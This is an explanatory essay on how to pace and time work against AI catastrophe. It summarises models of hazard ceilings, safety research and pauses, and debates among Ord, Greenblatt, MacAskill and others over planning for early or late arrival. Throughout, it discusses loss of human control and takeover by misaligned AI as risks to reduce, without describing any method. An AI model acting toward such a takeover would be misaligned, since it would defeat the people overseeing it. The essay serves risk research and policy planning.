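An unprotected capability may do no harm for months after it arrives, and the danger may keep growing during that time. The race leaves this period out because it treats the capability's arrival as the moment of failure. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period. Its hazard rate is the monthly chance of a catastrophe, rather than of a milestone's arrival, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. A catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

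Gan separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it grows with every month spent at that level. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows, so it depends on how much capability increases, not how quickly. Slowing down by itself leaves the total step hazard unchanged and increases the total state hazard, so it makes people safer only if the extra time produces enough protection to outweigh that increase.

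In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability F runs from 0, at the Automated Coder, to 1, at AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which protects against both kinds of hazard:

catastrophe hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × exp(−S)

Here h(F) is the state hazard per month, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability, and speed is the capability gained per month. Each 0.69 increase in S halves the hazard.

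At full speed, capability takes 18 months to rise from 0 to 1, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Capability accelerates so sharply that three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months. Gan then asks whether a regulator can guarantee both that the combined monthly hazard from three companies stays at or below about 4.9% and that no capability level is delayed by more than 12 months. The limit on delay is meant to prevent a rival from overtaking.

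Safety research needs at least 17.2 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it 5.8 times, and each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months is too short, and no rule would let the regulator keep both promises.

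That minimum leaves no computing power for developing the AI, so Gan devises a workable policy called "learn-then-replay". The laboratory spends up to a year on safety research alone, then follows the original development path. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year it can follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The next figures compare versions of this policy with development at full speed.

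| Policy | Lowest safety productivity at which it keeps both promises | Chance of catastrophe at the assumed productivity | Five-year customer services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75% | None |
| One year of safety research, then all spare computing power on safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| One year of safety research, then the usual 5% on safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |
| Cheapest version that works at the assumed productivity | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |

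If productivity is only 0.69 times the assumed value, the policy in the second row leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. It also leaves customers with no service until month 30.

In Gan's model, slowing down without improving safety can also raise the risk of catastrophe. A rule that sets minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety stretches the 18 months to 30. If safety research produces nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer at each dangerous level. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance by 4.7 points even without any learning, because the first AI model is not very dangerous and the computing power that builds up during the pause lets the laboratory pass through the dangerous levels faster. The pause could instead raise the risk if rapid gains are more than proportionally dangerous, as people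 who worry about a sudden leap after a pause believe.

Rules about computing power resemble date-based plans because they fix when each capability arrives but leave the risk uncertain. A ceiling on hazard fixes the risk instead, so the date is uncertain, as it is with a trigger. Gan's ceiling would delay development by 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half that level, and 52 months at a quarter of it.

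The figures are a scenario, not estimates. Gan took five judgements from a worked example by AI Futures Project: the 18 months, the 75%, the three companies, the year a rival would need to catch up, and a fall to a 40% chance of catastrophe if assessors could cap each company's risk. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, and Gan chose 8.3% so that a year's pause would produce that fall to 40%. Gan also assumed the even split between state and step hazard and the returns to extra research.

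Other people put the danger much lower. Gan mentions a 25% forecast of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. Gan reports that such figures leave the productivity requirements unchanged, but this is because the ceiling falls in proportion to the danger. If the full-speed chance of catastrophe were 10% and the ceiling stayed at 4.9% a month, the minimum time for safety research would be about 6 months instead of 17. The time needed depends on the required reduction in danger and the speed of safety research whatever the numbers are, but a regulator should not treat 17 months as an empirical finding.

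### Will early work fit the system that arrives?

Early work on safeguards may be wasted if the system that arrives is not the one they were designed for. Someone designing safeguards for the AI of 2016 would have had game-playing programs in mind, and the framework OpenAI wrote in 2023 lasted less than three years. Researchers who start later also have better tools, including AI that can help with the research.

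Gan's model offers a way to test how much this matters by comparing start dates for a 12-month pause in which the laboratory moves its capability research budget into safety. If knowledge keeps its full value, starting at once is best and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. The objection is strongest if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of early knowledge becomes useless by the end. Starting in month 9.2 is then best and cuts the chance to 27%, compared with 30% for starting at once. Even on these assumptions, which were chosen to favour waiting, starting at once achieves about 94% of the reduction that the best start date does.

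A monthly ceiling can make waiting necessary, though. Under the same unfavourable assumptions, but with a looser ceiling of 15% a month, only pauses that begin between months 13.5 and 15.8 succeed. Knowledge gained in an earlier pause fades too much to protect the final models, and a later pause begins after the hazard has passed the ceiling. This window is less than ten weeks long even in a model where everyone knows the current month and how capability will grow, so a real regulator would have trouble hitting it.

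The simple race gives a similar answer about wasted work. Suppose a safeguard takes three years to build, the capability has a constant hazard and a five-year median, and in two years it will be clear what kind of system to expect. If work starts then, the safeguard will be ready in five years, by which time there is a 50% chance that the capability has already arrived. If work starts now on a design with an even chance of being right, the risk is 34% if the design is right and 50% if the work has to begin again, for an average of 42%. Starting early therefore lowers the risk by eight percentage points, but has a 50% chance of wasting two years' work. It is clearly worthwhile if the capability could do serious enough harm.

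Planners can also make early work more likely to remain useful by choosing safeguards that suit many systems. A way to halt a training run, an isolated network, trained inspectors and the legal power to demand information would be useful for almost any AI, whereas a method for reading the internal workings of one design might not be useful for another. In the pacing model, too, the benefit of early work depends on how much of it carries over. An extra year of safety research at a laboratory's usual rate before the Automated Coder arrived would cut the minimum time needed afterwards from about 17 months to 13 if all of the research remained useful.

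### When other developers keep going

The scenario so far assumes that only the pausing developer's progress matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competitors. Three companies racing for commercial leadership go from the Automated Coder to the end of the scale in 18 months, whereas under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, this would take 69 months. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule.

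This weakens the case for using company-level triggers to gain time. Requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to only 54%, whereas the common rule on speed would lower it to 4%. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but it sets no limit on how fast they develop. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed shared thresholds at which each developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold. Until someone specifies it, nobody can work out how much warning it would give.

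A pause agreed between countries would also last only a limited time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a leading country and a follower that both stop advancing while their computing power keeps growing. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years it would need less than six, so the leader would have less time to detect the work and respond. In Gan's example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, and doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These figures rest on assumed national payoffs as well as on the earlier judgements, but the mechanism depends only on computing power growing during the pause. In that example, a safeguard that takes three years to prepare would not be ready in time if work on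 it began only when the pause did.

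## How should effort be divided between early and late arrival?

Besides building safeguards, people preparing for AI choose careers, found organisations and fund research, and some of these choices take many years to produce results. In a Forethought essay, Toby Ord argues for spreading probability over many years when forecasting AI's arrival, and discusses how to plan under that uncertainty.

Ord warns officials against treating expert disagreement as permission to assume whichever date is most convenient. He also warns them against waiting until the date becomes clear, when only crude responses will still be possible. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compares AI to a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The town below needs an evacuation plan, because a year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava. But it should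 also start on the earthworks, because it may have ten years.

Ord recommends hedging against early arrival, when the world would be least prepared, by giving it more effort than its probability alone would justify. He thinks governments hedge far too little. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety may hedge too much and neglect projects that take five years or more.

### What a slow project loses

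Ord gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. A book takes about that long to have a real effect, counting planning, writing, publication and a year or more for readers to respond. The risk of being too late therefore removes only a fifth of a book's expected value, though after *The Precipice* came out, Ord had thought there was no time to write another.

In general, a project that would be worth V if it finished before AI arrived, and that takes t years, has an expected value of

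V × S(t)

Suppose the project is worth m times as much as one that produces its benefit immediately. It is the better choice if m × S(t) is above 1, where S(t) is the chance of having enough time. A project worth three times as much is therefore better if that chance exceeds one third. Under a constant hazard, S(t) falls to 1/m after log₂(m) times the median wait, which gives the following limits.

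| Median wait for AI | Longest worthwhile project, if worth 3 times a quick one | If worth 10 times a quick one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 5 years | 7.9 years | 17 years |
| 12 years | 19 years | 40 years |

The last row is close to Ord's median. The first row is close to the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, which assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Ord told 80,000 Hours that planners should usually ask when such systems will exist, not when companies could have built them. If a moratorium delays AI until after 2035, researchers exploring new ways to align it have those extra years.

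Ord thinks a tenfold advantage is fairly common. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago he had to ask what "AI governance" meant, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. Both examples are successes, though, and a planner's average should include the organisations and fields that never grew. Overall, Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI's arrival.

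The formula also assumes that a late project is worth nothing. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* disputes this for alignment research, because AIs could take over an unfinished research programme. Without it, they would have to rely more on their own judgement about what to study. If a late project keeps a share r of its value, its expected value is V × [S + r(1 − S)]. Suppose a project is worth three times as much as a quick one and has a 25% chance of being finished in time. Its expected value is 0.75 if r is zero and 1.4 if r is 30%, compared with 1 for the quick project. The argument holds only if people can trust AI with the research, and it doesn't apply to work that an AI can't take over, such as a half-finished degree.

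### Why early scenarios can count for more

So far, we have assumed that a quick project is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. But it may matter more if AI arrives early, when few others are prepared. Forecasters use "leverage" to mean the expected impact of work in a scenario if that scenario happens.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, derived one reason why leverage should be higher in early scenarios. If nobody knows even roughly how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work on it adds about the same chance of solving it. One more year of work is then worth 1/r, where r is the total that people will do before they need the solution. A problem that comes late will have received more years of work, probably from more people, so an extra year adds less. The value of work on early scenarios relative to late ones is

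[p(early)/p(late)] × [n(early)/n(late)] × [r(late)/r(early)]

where p is the probability of each scenario and n is how relevant today's work will be to it. Cotton-Barratt counted AI within 20 years as early and AI in the 50 years after that as late. The median guesses of colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios, which multiply to 3.3. So extra work on early AI seemed about three times as valuable, even though early AI seemed less than a quarter as likely. The guesses varied enormously. Combining the lowest ones gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153.

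Leverage can reverse the choice between a quick project and a slow one. Suppose the quick project is worth 1 if AI arrives late and ℓ if it arrives before the slow project would finish. The slow project is worth m if AI arrives late and nothing otherwise. The slow project is better if

m > 1 + ℓ × (1 − S)/S

| Chance of enough time, S | Multiple needed with no extra leverage (ℓ = 1) | With ℓ = 3 | With ℓ = 10 |
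|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| 20% | 5 | 13 | 41 |

In the newsletter Multiplier, Trevor Levin compares two career plans. Someone can take an entry-level policy job in January 2027, or first spend two years on a master's degree and then be 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. If transformative AI arrived at the end of 2033, both plans would accomplish the same amount by then, because five years of work at 1.4 times the effectiveness equal seven years without the degree.

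Levin then replaces the single date with a distribution for when people will make the most important decisions about AI, with 15% of their importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had endorsed these figures in conversation. Decisions after 2036 affect both plans equally, so the scores leave them out. The degree now scores 63 (1.4 × 45), against 60 for starting work at once.

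Finally, Levin triples the weight on the years before 2029 and cuts the weight after 2036 to a third, which changes the distribution to 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The degree then scores 60 and the job 87. Levin took the multipliers from survey answers to a slightly different question and says they may be totally wrong. But in this example the job needs only slight extra leverage in the early years to score higher than the degree, since any multiplier above 1.2 for those years is enough.

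### Should most people plan for early arrival?

In a reply to Ord's essay, Greenblatt agrees that forecasts should be broad but thinks most people should still focus on early arrival. If AI arrives early, fewer people will have worked on the problem, and it is easier to plan work for a world that still resembles today's. Early arrival is also more dangerous, so Greenblatt thinks most kinds of work have more danger to reduce in that case. People may also think more clearly about a problem that feels close. He put the chance that AI fully automates AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.

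The table above shows how this differs from Ord's view. Suppose a five-year project is worth three times as much as a quick one, and work on early scenarios has three times the leverage. With Ord's 80% chance of enough time, the slow project is better because it needs to be worth only 1.75 times as much as the quick one. With Greenblatt's 50%, it would need to be worth four times as much, so the quick project is better. Without the extra leverage, the slow project would need to be worth only twice as much at 50%, so the quick project is better here only if early arrival is more likely than Ord thinks and early work has extra leverage. Ord and Greenblatt also use different milestones, and AI could automate AI research some time before it transforms the world.

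Greenblatt also argues that work aimed at early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes late, whereas work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. This assumption is already in the formula, which gives the quick project a value of 1 even if AI comes late. If the quick project were worthless in that case, the multiple the slow project needs would fall by exactly 1, which is a large change from 2 but a small one from 13.

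Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, argues that leverage depends on what the work is for. They compare full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, and separate two benefits:

- preventing an AI takeover, which is worth the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would otherwise be;
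- improving the future in other ways, such as by preventing a coup that uses AI, which is worth the improvement multiplied by the chance that no AI takeover happens.

Early arrival makes AI takeover more likely. That leaves more takeover risk to reduce, but it also lowers the expected value of any other improvement, because a takeover is more likely to wipe it out. For example, if the chance of takeover were 30% with early arrival and 10% with late arrival, the same improvement would be worth 29% more in the late scenario, because its chance of surviving would be 90% rather than 70%.

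To estimate the value of a future without takeover, MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chance of avoiding four failures in turn: extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, leaders with bad values, and poor collective reflection. Taylor's figures multiply to 21% for 2027, 27% for 2035 and 16% for 2045, though the note gives 14% for the last. MacAskill's multiply to 4.4%, 6.8% and 4.2%, so both rate 2035 highest. They expect more concentration of power if AI comes very soon and more influence for authoritarian governments if it comes late. On these figures, someone should prefer to work on the 2027 scenario only if they could cut takeover risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 times as many percentage points as in the 2035 scenario. MacAskill and Taylor warn that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day, so the distinction between the two benefits is more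 useful than the numbers.

The note concludes that experienced researchers who can start preventing takeover now should plan for early arrival. Funders should plan for arrival nearer 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, and later they may be able to pay for AI researchers. People trying to improve the future in other ways should tentatively plan for 2045. Greenblatt finds the case for 2045 the most persuasive objection to his own view. He doubts that a large share of work should go to improving the future in these other ways, or that such work has more leverage when AI arrives late, but he is very uncertain about both.

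### When to do which kind of work

Whether to do work now or later also depends on the kind of work. Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* gives "nearsightedness" as the main reason to wait. People who work on a distant danger may choose the wrong danger or the wrong solution, or do by hand what later tools would make easy. Ord thought specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later.

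Other work is worth more when it comes early. Changing course helps most before people have gone far in the wrong direction, and a skill is useful for longer if someone learns it sooner. An hour spent recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to be done in sequence, so it needs to start early. Ord therefore recommended building up people, money and influence over the following decade and concentrating on specific research after that. He was relying on surveys with medians of 2040 and 2050. That decade ended in 2024, so on his own timetable more of the effort should now go into direct work.

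By a simple rule, saving a resource for later raises its expected value as long as its growth rate exceeds the hazard rate of AI's arrival, which is higher when AI is expected sooner. According to Forethought, the effective altruism movement, which supplies much of the money for AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. A constant hazard with a 12-year median is about 6% a year, so saving is better. With a five-year median the hazard is 14%, which is within the range of growth rates. With a two-year median it is 35%, so it is better to use the resource now.

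In Cotton-Barratt's second model, extra work today raises all later work on the same problem by the same percentage. Under the median guesses, this growth made work on late AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI. The advantage of early scenarios therefore applies more to direct work than to recruiting. Both models used 2015 odds of 0.22 to 1 for early AI. If the odds were even and nothing else had changed, both would favour early scenarios, the first by a factor of 15 and the second by a factor of 3. But far more people work on early AI now than in 2015, which reduces the factor of 15.

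Under the rule that compares g with h, a funder should either spend everything or save everything, because the rule ignores diminishing returns. Cook and Corlouer included them in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). In their model, spending adds to research and to influence over AI developers, and the chance of success is an S-shaped function of both. They searched for the spending plan with the highest overall chance of success, weighting the chance at each date by the probability that AGI arrives then. The table gives the approximate share of its capital that a funder should have spent each year until 2030.

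| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Actual spending was at most 3%. When the problem is harder, funders should spend faster if AGI is likely to come soon. If it is likely to come late, they should save more, probably because they need more money to reach the steep part of the S-curve. In the model, giving up on a likely early arrival to save for an unlikely late one is best only in special cases, such as when success is unlikely soon but a few decades of preparation would make it much more likely.

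These percentages depend heavily on the model. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* also finds that shorter timelines call for faster spending, but its best rate stays below 5% a year even under an aggressive forecast. Cook (2022) used an extension of the 2022 model in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* to estimate how much a funder gains by changing its spending plan when its forecast changes. A funder that went from almost certain of a medium wait to almost certain of a short one would do 40% better by switching plans, compared with only 20% for the opposite change. This gives some support to leaning towards early arrival when the date is unclear.

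### What a high eventual probability justifies

The expression V × S(t) counts the case where advanced AI never arrives as having enough time, but a book about AI risk is of little use in that case. In the earlier worked example with a 10% never-share, the chance of no AI within five years is 79%, but the chance that AI arrives after that is 69%. With a 60% never-share, the figures are 91% and 31%. The difference matters a great deal when a funder compares work on AI with work on malaria, but hardly matters when someone compares two AI projects, because the never-share lowers the value of both by the same proportion.

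The probability that AI ever arrives therefore limits how much any preparation for it can be worth. How close a project comes to that limit depends on how long it takes and how quickly it goes out of date. Suppose AI is certain to arrive, with a constant hazard and a median wait of M years, and finished work loses half its usefulness every H years. Work finished today will on average retain H/(H + M) of its usefulness when AI arrives. For a project that takes five years, the expected share is H/(H + M) times the probability that AI takes longer than five years to arrive.

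| Median wait | Ready now, usefulness halves every 2 years | Takes 5 years, usefulness halves every 10 years | Takes 5 years, never goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 67% | 3% | 3% |
| 5 years | 29% | 33% | 50% |
| 20 years | 9% | 28% | 84% |
| 50 years | 4% | 16% | 93% |

The first column of percentages applies to a detailed plan for reducing risk with today's techniques, whose value depends mostly on when AI arrives. The other two columns better fit training researchers or building an institution. When the median arrival time changes from 5 to 50 years, the value of the detailed plan changes by a factor of more than seven, while the value of a five-year project that ages slowly changes by a factor of two. For projects that age slowly, the probability that AI ever arrives matters more than the exact date, unless AI is likely to arrive within a couple of years.

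Multiplier points out that some preparation for late arrival, such as a master's degree, is flexible, while research designed for AI in the 2040s depends on guesses about what that AI will be like. Ord's Forethought essay says that even by 2035, other companies could be leading, and American export controls could have given China 13 years to build its own chip industry. He therefore advises people planning for late arrival to rely less on the present details of AI and politics, and not to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge now.

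Someone who is 90% sure that advanced AI will come, but has no opinion about when, can justify treating it as a major problem. They can also justify training people and creating institutions that would suit many kinds of AI, provided the upkeep is affordable. If upkeep costs 5% of the original price each year and the median wait is 20 years, total upkeep before AI arrives will average 1.4 times the original price. But their belief does not justify leaving a degree unfinished or spending a third of an endowment every year, because those choices depend on a substantial chance of early arrival. It also does not justify putting everything off, because, as Forethought notes, delaying some of the work for late arrival has drawbacks.

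### Dividing the work among people

A community can prepare for several dates at once. Suppose it has 100 units of effort, early arrival has a 30% chance, and returns diminish as in Cotton-Barratt's first model. If nobody else will help, the best division is 30 units for early arrival and 70 for late arrival. If others will later add 100 units to preparing for late arrival, the community should now put 60 units into preparing for early arrival. If they will add 233 or more, it should put all 100 units into early arrival. The best division depends heavily on how much help will come later, and recruiting that help counts as work for late arrival.

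Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, reports Ord's advice that governments and the safety community should make sure somebody is working on each plausible period, while individuals specialise. He thinks people who can achieve something now should continue, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade should not give it up because AI might come first. Even Greenblatt, who wants most people to focus on early arrival, has argued elsewhere that too little effort goes into building up the community working on such problems.

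Fear of wasted effort can bias these choices toward either early or late arrival. Cotton-Barratt thought it was hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on an early scenario that would probably never happen and would look foolish afterwards. Wiblin describes the opposite worry, that AI will suddenly make years of work on a long project obsolete. In either case, people may regret a choice that was right given what they knew.

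It is also unclear how the field divides its effort today. Ord suspects that it is betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it, but says the full range of work is hard to know. Levin, in Multiplier, is not sure that the field is far from the division his own weights imply, with 44% on the years before 2029. Settling this would require counting the people and money behind each project and grouping them by the arrival date the project assumes.
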